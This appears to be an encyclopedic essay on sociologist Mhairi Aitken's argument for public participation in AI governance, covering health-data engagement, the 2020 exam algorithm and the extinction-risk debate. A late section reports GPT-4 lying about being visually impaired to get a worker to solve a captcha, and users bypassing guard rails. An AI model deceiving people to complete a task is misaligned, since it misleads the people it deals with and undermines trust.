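# Mhairi Aitken's case for public participation in AI governance

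## Aitken's career and the health data research behind her case

Mhairi Aitken is a British sociologist who studies the social and ethical aspects of data use and artificial intelligence (AI). She argues that people affected by an AI system, whether or not they use it, should help shape how companies develop it and how governments regulate it. Her argument grew out of her work on the use of patients' medical records for research, which she studied for almost ten years before turning to AI.

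### From patient records to AI

Aitken was a research fellow at the University of Edinburgh from 2009 to 2018. According to a staff biography from The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, she held public engagement posts at Edinburgh with the Scottish Health Informatics Programme (SHIP) and the Farr Institute of Health Informatics Research, a UK-wide body that followed it. SHIP developed ways to link electronic patient records across Scotland with each other and with non-medical data while protecting patients' confidentiality.

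She then joined Newcastle University Business School to work on FinTrust, a publicly funded study of machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) in banking. According to her author profile at The Conversation, a news site for academics' writing, the project was mainly concerned with whether automated lending leads to bias and shuts some people out of financial services. Her work on banking included focus groups with members of the public. After Newcastle, she became an ethics fellow in the Turing's Public Policy Programme. By July 2025, according to QuantIC's short profile *Mhairi Aitken* (2025), she was a senior fellow who led the institute's research on children and AI and also worked on generative AI and regulation.

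She left the Turing at some point in the following nine months. On 10 April 2026, The Independent's *Should parents worry about their children using AI?* said she "used to work" there and was now co-founder and director of Our AI Collective, a community interest company, which is a British legal form for businesses that exist to benefit a community. CorpSignals' *Our Ai Collective Cic*, a copy of company register data, gives its incorporation date as 17 September 2025, but this does not establish whether she had left the Turing by then. Her co-founder, Steph Wright, was instrumental in developing Scotland's national AI strategy, according to the author's note to Wright (2026) in *AI and Women in Scotland’s Future*.

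According to *Our AI Collective*, its entry in the Mapping the Arts and Humanities directory of UK research bodies, the company seeks to strengthen "civic power", help communities understand AI, question the idea that the technology's course is inevitable, challenge systems built for profit, and rethink technology in the service of justice and public benefit. Its four strands of work are Critical AI Literacy; Civic Participation and Dialogue; Community-led Research and Storytelling; and Trusted Source. It works with We and AI, a volunteer organisation that wants the public to have more say in whether and how institutions use AI.

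At Edinburgh, Aitken ran public engagement from inside research programmes whose researchers wanted to use the public's data. Since moving to Our AI Collective, she has had no such programme to defend.

### Public engagement and its levels

Public engagement is a two-way exchange in which members of the public inform research, policy or practice. Participation is engagement that gives people some influence over a decision. *Consensus Statement on Public Involvement and Engagement with Data Intensive Health Research* (Aitken, Tully and colleagues, 2019) divides activities described as engagement or participation into three levels, which can overlap. Awareness raising gives the public information, consultation gathers people's ideas, preferences or concerns, and empowerment builds people's skills and capacities and strengthens democracy.

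For a database of hospital records, for example, a leaflet raises awareness, a survey on which uses patients would accept is consultation, and a panel of patients with a say over which researchers get access comes closer to empowerment. If the hospital did nothing beyond the leaflet, that would not count as engagement under the definition above. Aitken and colleagues likewise treat information as a necessary part of engagement but deny that informing people is enough.

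How people arrive at their views also matters. Few patients have thought about record linkage, so a survey on it may collect first reactions. To address this, practitioners favour deliberation, in which participants learn about the issue, hear different views and reason together before giving their own. Deliberation takes more time per person than a survey and so usually reaches far fewer people, which is a drawback when a database covers a whole population.

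### care.data and the social licence

A social licence is public acceptance of a practice, which legal permission alone does not secure. Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, trace the idea to two sources. The sociologist Everett Hughes wrote about the licence that certain occupations receive to carry out particular activities. Largely separately, writers on corporate responsibility described a "social licence to operate" in industries such as Australian mining, where a company that obeys the law but loses public approval may face delays, damage to its brand and new regulation. Carter and colleagues, whose case was care.data, brought the concept into the field of health data, according to a later review, *The social licence for data-intensive health research*.

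care.data was a plan to extract records every month from general practitioners' (GPs') surgeries across England and send them to a central body, the Health and Social Care Information Centre. It had a firm legal basis. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 empowered the centre to obtain information that identified patients, and GPs' contracts with the National Health Service (NHS) obliged them to hand it over unless a patient opted out. There was also some reason to expect public support. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences had claimed strong approval for research on medical records, and had blamed over-cautious NHS organisations and regulators for holding such research back.

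NHS England, which ran the public information campaign, sent leaflets to 26.5 million households, according to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*, a legal study of the episode. Carter and colleagues write that the leaflet was easy to mistake for junk mail. It mentioned care.data only to point readers to a website, and it came without an opt-out form. It explained the benefits of sharing records but not the risks, although the Information Centre acknowledged a small risk that someone could re-identify patients with rare diseases. Within weeks, patients and doctors objected so strongly that the scheme stopped in February 2014 for a planned six months.

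Carter and colleagues give three reasons. The first concerns "warrants of trust", the signs that reassure people that an undertaking is legitimate and that someone is protecting them. Volunteers in medical studies seldom rely on the details of a consent form, but the form still matters to them as a sign of good faith, and the leaflet was a poor sign. The second reason is the GP's role. Patients confide in their doctor on the understanding that what they say stays among the people who care for them, and monthly extraction broke with that. *Community views on the secondary use of general practice data*, a later study, adds that a GP may hold information on several generations of one family, so broad support for reusing health data may not extend to these records. Carter and colleagues' third reason is that it was unclear whether care.data was a public good, since its six official aims ranged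 from better outcomes for patients to economic growth.

If the protest were the only evidence that the scheme lacked a social licence, it would be close to circular to explain the protest by the missing licence. Carter and colleagues avoid this by setting out conditions in advance, based on earlier research showing that people who cooperate with medical studies expect participation to be voluntary, reciprocal and free of exploitation, and to serve the public good. Carter and colleagues concede that those findings come mostly from people who agreed to take part in specific projects, and may not apply to a whole population whose records go into a database by default. So the case shows that a lawful scheme can fail because the public does not accept it, but it is weaker evidence that more engagement would have saved this one. Better leaflets and earlier consultation might have dealt with the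 first reason, but a patient who objected to anyone outside the surgery reading her notes would have kept objecting unless NHS England changed the scheme.

### From seeking trust to being trustworthy

In early interviews with SHIP's Scientific Management Group, Aitken's team found that most of the scientists running the programme saw public trust as a goal of engagement but disagreed about how to get it. Some expected trust to rise once people knew more about SHIP. Others hoped to learn what the public objected to and adapt the programme. Aitken, Cunningham-Burley and Pagliari (2016) report this disagreement in *Moving from trust to trustworthiness* and favour the second approach.

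Aitken and her co-authors argue against the deficit model, the assumption that people mistrust science because they know too little about it. They object that the model treats the public as passive recipients and science as the holder of the right answers, that its central claim that understanding leads to acceptance remains unproven, and that its adherents never ask whether the science in question deserves trust. Drawing on earlier critics, they add that public engagement has often continued the same approach, with scientists now trying to repair a lack of trust rather than a lack of understanding. They argue that research institutions should instead examine their own conduct and what would make it trustworthy.

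More trust is therefore not always a sign that an engagement exercise has succeeded. If an institution is not trustworthy, people are right to mistrust it, and a consultation that makes them more trusting harms them. *Grandma's House*, a recent account of a partnership between a community and a university, makes the point more strongly, describing mistrust as a rational and protective response for communities that have experienced exclusion or discrimination.

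The evidence in the 2016 paper comes from eight focus groups held across Scotland between October 2010 and February 2011, with 50 participants in total, aged from 16 to their 70s. Aitken's team recruited them largely through existing groups, including patient support groups for diabetes and mental health, a youth centre and an organisation for people from minority ethnic backgrounds. The team then held a workshop for 28 delegates at a SHIP conference in September 2011, where researchers, government analysts, data controllers and lay representatives discussed what makes a researcher trustworthy and whether procedures meant to increase trust help or hinder research.

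Participants who trusted researchers to act in the public interest tended to support SHIP's aims, while those who doubted researchers' motives did not. One man in a mental health group, who called his own answer "very simple and naive", reasoned that the state already knew most things about people and could treat them better if it knew more.

Aitken and colleagues chose participants for variety and make no claim about public opinion at large. Most of the groups included someone with research experience, and one consisted entirely of social scientists. Focus groups can show that people's judgements of trustworthiness affect their support, but not whether those judgements are correct. The claim that institutions should be trustworthy, and not just appear so, rests on the argument against the deficit model, which is a good argument even without the focus group evidence.

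### The 2019 consensus statement

In April 2017 the Farr Institute's public engagement team held a workshop in Manchester to agree on what good engagement with health data research requires. Simon Denegri of INVOLVE, a British body that promotes public involvement in health research, chaired it. The 31 participants came from the UK, Ireland, Australia, Canada, Finland and the Netherlands. The organisers found them through literature searches, their own networks and recommendations. Participants moved between four tables for small group discussions, which the team recorded and transcribed. Aitken turned the transcripts into a first report, and she and three colleagues then drafted a statement. They sent it for comment to the participants, some invitees who had missed the workshop and the Farr Institute's four public panels, and revised it several times until every author accepted it.

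Its premise is that the public is part of the solution rather than "a problem to be overcome." Aitken and colleagues also explain why health data research makes engagement both harder and more necessary than a clinical trial does. Researchers running a trial meet their volunteers and can ask them directly, whereas a data project may cover an entire population, often without anyone's explicit consent. Its analysts typically have no contact with the people in the data, who usually cannot see the records or find out who uses them.

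The statement has eight principles:

1. Institutions should commit themselves to engagement at every level, including their leadership, and act on the findings.
2. Organisers should have a clear purpose. They should explain why they are engaging people and what could change as a result.
3. They should be transparent about the research, about the engagement itself and about how decisions come about.
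4. Communication should run in both directions. Disagreement is welcome, and consensus need not be the outcome.
5. Engagement should be inclusive and accessible. Members of the public are "competent deliberators", and it falls to facilitators to adapt their language and the format of events.
6. It should be ongoing, starting early in a project, in place of one-off events.
7. Organisers should design it to produce impact, which means change that someone can identify, and should report back to participants. The benefits should extend to participants and wider society as well as to researchers.
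8. Organisers should evaluate both the process and its results, and take participants' own views into account when they do.

Several of these principles address a complaint, acknowledged by Aitken and her co-authors, that much engagement is tokenistic or cosmetic, with institutions consulting the public for appearance's sake and no real chance that a decision will change. The first and seventh principles are the strictest here because both require an institution that consults and then changes nothing to explain why.

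The participants behind the statement were mostly specialists in engagement or in public attitudes to data, including practitioners, policy people and academics (chiefly social scientists). Representatives of the four public panels also took part, but panel members have already chosen to give their time to this work. The participants' agreement is good evidence of what experienced practitioners think engagement should look like. It does not show whether engagement improves research, or whether projects that follow the eight principles do better than projects that ignore them. People who run public engagement for a living were also unlikely to conclude that institutions should do less of it.

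The statement is also in some tension with the 2016 paper, in which Aitken and her co-authors criticised engagement whose real goal was to raise trust in science. Three years later, the larger group recommended its principles partly on the grounds that they would help "secure the social licence" for data-intensive research, which assumes that the research should go ahead. The principles require organisers to listen and make changes, but none covers the case in which people learn about a project, think it over together and want it stopped.

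## Her argument that affected people should shape AI governance

In her later work on AI, Aitken takes up questions that the consensus statement left open, such as whether and for what purposes anyone should use a given system, and who gets to answer. She has made her case in pieces, across papers, interviews and comments to the press. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People make AI. They choose what a system is for, what data it learns from and where to use it.
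2. Those choices affect people who had no part in them, including some who never use the system.
3. The people affected know things about its effects that the developers do not.
4. So a company or government that leaves them out governs AI less fairly and with worse information.

Aitken stated the opening premise most directly in a 2023 Research Live interview, *Mhairi Aitken in seven*, where she called AI's design and use "human, social processes". If AI were a natural phenomenon instead, nobody would be responsible for it and only technical experts would have much to add. She objected to the habit of describing AI as highly technical, because it "closes down discussions and limits who can contribute".

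The second premise is hard to dispute. Social services can use software to pick out families whose children may be at risk, and their parents may never learn that the software exists.

Aitken and Briggs (2022) argue in *Engaging children with AI ethics* that lived experience and an understanding of the setting where a system will operate are forms of expertise. In one of their examples, a ten-year-old asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge, and it suggested something dangerous. Alexa had taken the idea from a website where parents, who already knew of the danger, were warning each other about it.

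The fact that affected people have useful knowledge does not by itself show that they should have influence over decisions. Amazon could interview parents, learn what they know and still decide everything alone. To show that parents should have influence, Aitken also needs either the point about fairness or some evidence that organisations disregard what people merely tell them.

### Three reasons for engagement

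Aitken and Briggs sort an organisation's possible reasons for engaging people into normative, instrumental and substantive ones. They take the scheme from Daniel Fiorino's 1990 article on environmental risk and a 2004 pamphlet on public engagement with science by James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis. The normative reason for engaging children is that the organisation's system may affect them and it is right to ask them. The instrumental reason is that engagement serves the organisation's own goals, such as keeping customers' trust, preparing for regulation or looking ethical. The substantive reason is that engagement leads to better results for society, because citizens help to shape a decision instead of supplying opinions for others to use.

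Aitken and Briggs distrust engagement done only for instrumental reasons, which they think can end in "purely cosmetic" exercises. If a company consults people to win their trust, a consultation that wins trust and changes nothing meets the company's goal, and it costs less than one that forces a redesign. But instrumental and substantive reasons are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Aitken and Briggs count a social licence for AI among the benefits of the substantive approach, and a social licence is also valuable to the company that holds it.

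They also want a "critical public", meaning people who can question AI systems and hold developers to account. They argue that schools should prepare children for that role as well as for jobs in AI, and that children can begin to play it now. This goes further than consultation, in which a company decides whom to ask and about what, because a critical public can raise problems that no company has asked about.

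### The exam grades of 2020

Aitken and Briggs cite the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used in 2020 as an example of the harm algorithms can do. It was a statistical model, but the review *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, draws lessons from it for AI as well.

Ministers had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Schools submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils within each grade. Exam boards then adjusted the grades, relying heavily on how earlier pupils at the same school had done. According to Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* (2020), however, groups of five or fewer received their teachers' grades, which were typically higher, and groups of between five and 15 received a mixture. Independent schools were more likely to have such small classes. Schools Week's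 *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* (2020) reported that around 40% of the calculated A-level grades were lower than the schools' own. After an outcry, Ofqual announced on 17 August that the schools' grades would stand.

The normative reason for involving students in this case is that their next steps in life depended on the result. It is also far from obvious that a pupil should lose a grade because of the results of earlier pupils at her school.

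Ofqual had an instrumental reason too, since it needed public confidence and lost it. In *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series*, Halfon (2020) set out the findings of the House of Commons Education Committee, which he chaired. The committee criticised Ofqual and the Department for Education for, among other things, having no effective communication plan to manage expectations. A good plan might have reduced the anger at Ofqual without changing any grades, which is the kind of success that Aitken and Briggs distrust.

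The substantive reason is that students, parents and teachers could have told Ofqual where the model would go wrong, and some did when it ran a two-week public consultation in April 2020. Ofqual received 12,623 responses, including about 4,300 from parents, 3,800 from teachers and 1,900 from students. The UK government's *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020), which analyses the responses, quotes a teacher who feared that strong pupils would be "unfairly penalised due to poor performance of their predecessors". Others pointed out that results in small schools vary widely from year to year. A teachers' group warned that the model would hold back improving schools, which tend to serve deprived communities.

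Ofqual already knew much of this. Halfon writes that it was aware of the problem for high achievers in historically weak schools, but thought few would be affected and expected appeals to deal with those cases. It also knew that the model favoured small schools, but found no solution and went ahead. In March, before the public could comment, ministers had directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades, as far as possible, close to that of earlier years. This constraint shaped the model more than any other.

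The case supports Aitken's view that being heard is different from having influence. It gives weaker support to her third premise, because ignorance was not Ofqual's main problem. It also gives some reason to doubt that more participation would have prevented the failure. In the same consultation, 54% of those who answered the question agreed that an approach emphasising schools' past results was likely to be fairest for all students, and about a third disagreed. However, the respondents were self-selected, and they were judging a principle rather than individual students' grades. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that where regulators tested acceptability, they mostly tested the process of calculating grades rather than its impact on individuals. It is unclear whether a deliberative panel that had worked through the cases of a few imaginary pupils would have reached a different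 view from the 54%.

Aitken and Briggs go too far when they write that the algorithm "exacerbated existing inequalities". It did favour small classes, but according to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the regulators' own analyses showed that gaps in attainment between groups did not widen. Schools Week noted that Ofqual's interim report found a larger drop in A* to C grades among pupils from poorer backgrounds, but a later Ofqual analysis found no evidence that they had lost out. These findings are compatible, because poorer pupils' grades may fall further below their teachers' estimates than richer pupils' grades do while the gap between the two groups stays the same as the year before.

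Ofqual argued, according to a committee transcript published by UK Parliament, that standardisation had reduced private schools' advantage overall. If that is right, the protest made the result less fair between types of school, though many students found it easier to accept. Camden reports in *‘Fundamental mistake’ to believe algorithm grades would ‘ever be acceptable to public’* that Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs the "fundamental mistake" had been to believe the public would ever accept the calculated grades.

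### The extinction statement and the AI summit

In 2023 Aitken made her argument in a dispute about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

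Aitken's reply appears in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a collection of comments for journalists. She called the idea of a superintelligent AI that threatens humanity unrealistic and false. She thought technology companies were using it as a "distraction technique" that drew attention away from their own decisions while governments were drafting rules, and that it shifted accountability from the people who build AI to AI itself. In June she wrote in New Scientist that such claims were scary, "but not because they are true". She was concerned that they were redirecting the conversation about what responsible AI development means.

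Her objection is therefore partly about who gets heard. If the main danger is a future superintelligence, the obvious people to consult are those who know how to build one, and many of them work for the companies in question. A woman whose bank refused her a loan based on an algorithm's recommendation has little to add to that discussion, but she can give first-hand evidence if the main danger is unfair lending.

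Others in the same collection shared Aitken's priorities but were less certain than she was. Maria Liakata, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, thought people's misuse of AI deserved the highest priority, but also that extinction risk "should indeed be discussed and mitigated".

The UK's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was then planning an international summit on AI safety, and Aitken urged him to put affected communities and civil society at its centre. Shortly before the summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that it had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", as Cantwell-Corn (2023) reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents 48 British unions, helped to coordinate the letter, and Amnesty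 International signed it.

The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) papers supports part of the complaint. It includes 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 from industry, 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral organisations, so industry did not dominate by number of organisations. Half of the industry guests were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Several guests were prominent critics of AI's present harms, among them the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which had also signed the open letter. Aitken's employer, the Turing, attended too.

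But the list contains no trade union and no children's organisation. The plan for invitations left little room for either. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) quotes Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, as saying that the venue was small and the guests would be roughly divided among ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. The plan had no separate category for people who had been affected by AI systems.

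The government replied that it had listened to people before the summit. Its summary of engagement, one of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) papers, describes 24 events, some held in partnership with the Turing, and calls the effort a "truly inclusive public dialogue". Hundreds of people and organisations took part, and they raised bias, disinformation and job losses as well as the risks on the summit's agenda. Some suggested that citizen engagement was central to gathering representative information. Yet the only parts open to the general public were question and answer sessions on X and LinkedIn, according to City AM's *Why the next part of the Government’s AI safety plan*. This was consultation in the consensus statement's terms, and mostly of organisations.

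### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

People who take existential risk seriously have two good replies to Aitken. First, a company executive may welcome a distraction and still be right about the risk. Second, that motive is a poor explanation for some of the people who gave the warning, such as Hinton, who had left Google that same month to speak about the dangers of AI.

The other reply is that "distraction" is a claim about cause and effect, and those who made it in 2023 rarely offered evidence for it. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written by a group of AI researchers and published in Noema, made the most developed case, arguing that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. That is true, but it does not show which concerns lose attention. Worry about one danger from AI might displace worry about an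 unrelated subject, or it might make people more curious about AI's other dangers.

The limited evidence from 2023 mostly suggests that attention to existential risk did not crowd out concern about AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced five months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources, called it "quite comprehensive". In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave her organisation $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. Google searches for leading AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose after the spring's burst of coverage. The estimated effect of interest in existential risk on those searches was near zero for most topics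 and negative for copyright.

None of this evidence is strong. Interest in AI of every kind was growing, so attention to present harms could have risen, but by less than it otherwise would have. The estimate from search data is valid only if nothing else was driving both trends. Foundations plan their grants months ahead, so a change in priorities might have shown up only later.

The summit is the best evidence on Aitken's side. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected with existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The government's reason was that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. An international meeting has to choose its subjects, and leaving out unfair lending does not stop a financial regulator from acting on it. Still, a place on the agenda at Bletchley was worth having,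 because prime ministers do not host summits on harms such as unfair lending.

The available evidence shows that talk of extinction took up most of one important meeting, but nobody has shown that it weakened action on present harms in general. Much of the disagreement would disappear if the two sides agreed on how large the risk is. A negligible risk would deserve almost no attention, even if discussing it did no harm to other causes, but it would be strange to call the subject a distraction if there is a serious chance of everyone dying within a few decades.

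### Do AI systems do what they are programmed to do?

Aitken was confident that the risk is negligible partly because she saw AI systems as "computer programmes that do what they are programmed to do", as she told the Science Media Centre.

This is wrong in an important sense for the language models behind today's chatbots, because programmers write the code that trains such a model but not its answers. Training adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings until the model produces the sort of output its makers reward, and the makers then have to test it to find out how it behaves. In comments printed beside Aitken's, Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, noted that language models made up facts and that users could often get past the "guard rails" developers had added. No one had programmed either result. Cohn took some comfort from the models' inability to construct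 complex plans reliably, but he was describing the systems of 2023, and the point is much less comforting in 2026.

Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) makes a more careful version of Aitken's claim. It discusses a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari tells as a warning, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired to get a human worker to solve a captcha (a test meant to keep out bots). The article points out that people running the exercise had nudged the model when it lost track of the task. It explains the lie by noting that producing plausible text is "precisely what the technology is made to do", and a visual impairment is a plausible reason for needing help.

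This makes the story a good deal less horrifying. But "made to do" now means something much looser than "programmed to do". OpenAI made a system that generates likely words, and in that situation the likely words were a lie to a stranger. This explains why a model might deceive someone without any malice or plan of its own. It doesn't rule out that a more capable model, with more control over real systems, would do something worse.

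None of this makes catastrophe probable. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They describe the idea that AI could escape human control as "highly contested". This is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of extinction, and equally to doubt Aitken's claim that the whole idea is false.

### What survives if the risk is real

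Her point about accountability does not depend on the mistaken premise, and may be stronger without it. Releasing a model is the company's decision even if the company cannot fully predict what the model will do, and a more serious one than releasing a program whose every step an engineer wrote.

The normative reason for participation also becomes stronger, because a bank that automates its lending affects its applicants, while a company that risks human survival affects everyone, and almost none of them agreed to it. Some who fear extinction also see it as a reason to involve the public. Krueger (2023), in *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?*, accepted that existential risk is more speculative than bias, but argued that the basic solution to both is the same and called for a "robust public discussion".

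The claim that affected people have special knowledge is weaker when the risk is losing control of a superintelligent machine. A student knows what it is like to receive a grade based on other people's results, and a loan applicant knows what the bank's form left out. Nobody has experienced losing control of such a machine, so affected people have no special evidence about how likely that is. They can still say how much risk they would accept, and in return for what, if lay people are competent to judge such matters, which critics of participation dispute.

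Aitken would have to give up her advice that regulators should concentrate on present risks "rather than" speculative ones. The signatories of the open letter also complained of speculation about remote risks, but their request was easier to defend. They wanted those most exposed to AI's harms to have an equal seat at the table, and they argued, as Cantwell-Corn reports, that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". A government could accept both points and keep the risk of extinction on its agenda.

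## Objections to public participation and the evidence on them

### Is AI too technical for lay people?

Sceptics about participatory democracy, such as Jason Brennan in his 2016 book *Against Democracy*, doubt that most citizens can deal with complex policy questions even in good circumstances. AI looks particularly hard because few people could explain how a language model produces its answers, and a developer might replace a model before a panel had learned enough to discuss it. Some people in the industry share the worry. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) quotes a start-up employee who asked what it means to engage people who are affected by state-of-the-art systems but know little about them.

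Aitken gave her fullest reply in *In pursuit of socially-minded data-intensive innovation in banking* (Aitken, Ng and colleagues, 2021). She and her co-authors argue that people can deliberate about AI's role in their lives without a detailed technical understanding of it, and that requiring one would be a serious barrier to democratic engagement. People contribute their lived experience, which Aitken counts as expertise. She and her co-authors accept that explainable AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can inspect and understand, is an important goal, but they don't think public engagement needs to wait for it.

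Public participation works better for some questions than for others. Statisticians should judge whether a new fraud detector catches more fraud than the old one. But whether the bank should freeze an account as soon as the detector flags it depends partly on what happens to a customer who then can't pay her rent, and she knows more about that than the statisticians do. Many questions require both kinds of knowledge. For example, a lender that wants to treat two groups fairly may have to choose between equal approval rates and equal error rates, and a public panel can't choose sensibly until somebody explains the difference.

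Organisers can also make a question harder than it needs to be. Helena Hollis, a researcher at the advocacy group Connected by Data, told a conference that only certain people can answer if organisers ask what AI can do, but anyone can say what sort of life they want and how AI might support it (Computer Weekly, *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public*).

The evidence in the banking paper comes from five focus groups that Aitken's team held in and near Newcastle between September and November 2019. The 23 participants included members of a seniors' group, residents of a rural town, young professionals and nine students. They needed no knowledge of financial technology to take part. Each group talked for about an hour, partly about real examples that the researchers described.

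One example was the gambling blocker, a setting customers can switch on to make their bank refuse payments to betting shops and gambling websites. Banks may use AI to recognise those payments. Most participants liked the idea, mainly because it was voluntary, and some wanted similar blocks on cigarettes, fast food or shopping. But a postgraduate student worried that mortgage lenders would see that an applicant had used a blocker and treat him as a bad risk, which would penalise people for dealing with an addiction. A woman in the rural group asked what would happen with a joint account if one partner dominated the other. Others thought a determined gambler would withdraw cash instead.

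Another example was Open Banking, the rules that have required British banks since January 2018 to let customers share their financial data with other organisations. Nobody in any group had heard of it. After the researchers explained it, participants asked how long firms would keep the data, whether loan sharks would use it to find people in financial trouble, and whether a future government could change the law to get access to it.

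A bank would benefit from considering the mortgage problem before launching a blocker, and the student needed no knowledge of machine learning to see it. To that extent, the focus groups support Aitken's reply. They are weaker evidence about deliberation, since an hour leaves little time to learn about a subject and hear opposing views. The researchers also judged the quality of the discussion themselves, without a scoring scheme or a comparison group. *Keeping it human*, a companion paper, reports that participants were largely positive about AI that speeds up financial processes but consistently wanted human judgement or oversight. That demand is reasonable, but it is unclear how much oversight they would have wanted if they had known what it cost.

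*The resilience of pandemic digital deliberation* (Elstub, Thompson and colleagues, 2021), which Aitken co-wrote, did use a scoring scheme. It analysed two online forums that met between May and July 2020 to discuss the use of personal data in the Covid-19 pandemic, including contact tracing apps. Organisers chose 29 of 54 volunteers in England and 16 of 122 in Wales. Participants in each country split into three small groups, which met on Zoom with a facilitator.

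The researchers took one small group from each forum and coded all 260 contributions from its members. They used an adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index, which scores a discussion on criteria such as whether speakers stay on topic, give reasons for what they want and respect each other. Each percentage below is a share of the contributions to which that measure applied.

| Measure | England | Wales |
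|---|---|---|
| Contributions relevant to the topic | 96% | 81% |
| Demands with no reason given | 29% | 15% |
| Demands with a thorough justification | 19% | 30% |
| Demands that appealed to the common good or to marginalised groups | 64% | 62% |
| Lowest score for respect towards counterarguments | 70% | 100% |

Elstub and colleagues conclude that the deliberation was of good quality and that participants struggled most with justifying their demands completely. The last row suggests a bigger weakness in respect towards counterarguments. All 24 Welsh contributions scored on this measure got the lowest possible mark, as did 43 of the 61 English ones. The numbers are small, but responding to opposing arguments is a large part of what separates deliberation from an exchange of opinions.

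The index also measures how people talk, not whether they are right, so a sceptic could accept every favourable score and still doubt that the participants understood contact tracing well enough to set conditions for it. The participants had volunteered, and members of the research team had organised both forums.

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a project that comes closer to testing results. In WeBuildAI, donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations helped to design an algorithm for allocating donations. On historical data, the algorithm gave organisations serving communities with more poverty and less access to food higher priority than staff had. So people without technical training can help to specify a fairly technical system. Whether the algorithm's allocations were better depends on a judgement of the kind participants were asked to make, such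 as how much weight to give need relative to the distance a volunteer has to drive.

Speed is the harder part of the objection. The Covid forums show that organisers can set up a discussion within months of an emergency, but a discussion of one particular AI model soon goes out of date. The mortgage problem has stayed relevant for longer because it arises whichever software the bank uses to recognise gambling. Public engagement can keep up with AI if it deals mostly with uses and limits, but it is much less useful for deciding, a week before release, whether a new model is safe.

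That decision needs technical experts, and Britain's regulators may not have enough of them. In February 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined whether regulators had the resources, expertise and powers to deal with harms from AI. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, at least 13 regulators have responsibilities relating to AI, but none is dedicated to it.

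### Participation without influence

Aitken agrees with much of the complaint that participation is often cosmetic or serves the people who run it. She studied the problem before she worked on health data. *Locating 'power' in wind power planning processes* (Aitken, McDonald and Strachan, 2008) analysed letters of objection to a wind power development and found that objectors could delay a decision but do little more. Much of the earlier literature had treated local opposition as a main reason for the slow growth of renewable energy.

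In 2010 Aitken published an article in *Planning Theory* on whether public participation in Scottish land-use planning is empowerment or social control. Her planning research drew on the social theorist Steven Lukes, who distinguished three ways of exercising power: winning an open dispute, keeping an issue off the agenda, and shaping what people want so that no dispute arises. A planning process may look fair if one considers only open disputes, because anyone can object, but the people in charge also decide which objections count as relevant. A company has the same advantage if it asks the public how its chatbot should answer medical questions, but not whether it should answer them.

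However, officials may have considered objections that they went on to reject. A wind farm supplies electricity to people well beyond the village whose view it affects, and neighbours who could block every application would have too much power. To show that participation in planning was cosmetic, one would need to know whether good objections ever changed an outcome, and what reasons officials gave when they didn't.

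The public had even less influence in the AI companies that Groves and colleagues studied. Between September 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed nine people who worked at commercial AI labs and three outside specialists. The interviewees approved of participation, and some thought companies were obliged to involve the public. But the method they mentioned most was consulting outsiders, generally subject experts, about a product's design or usability. Participants had no power to decide anything. One employee of a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

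Most of the obstacles were mundane. Participation takes money and staff time long before it produces anything useful. Few employees were trained for it, it was often unclear whose job it was, and companies did not reward the people who took it on. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned, since they might regard it as intellectual property. General-purpose models made participation harder, because it is difficult to ask people about the effects of a system with so many possible uses.

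The researchers sent 47 direct invitations to get this small sample, and many of the interviewees were already interested in participation or responsible AI. These interviewees were probably more likely than their colleagues to know of good examples, yet they could describe only a few. This suggests that good examples are rare, although some interviewees may have left out confidential work.

These interviews are now dated, since the last of them took place about two months after the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic's later Collective Constitutional AI project used an "ethical constitution" and repeated feedback to try to align a model with shared values. Mushkani and colleagues include it among nine examples of participatory AI and report that its main result was to expose tensions between ethical frameworks. They also observe that when private companies lead participation, they largely keep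 control of decisions about training data and a model's behaviour. By their account, Anthropic's project went further than the product feedback of 2022 but left the company in charge.

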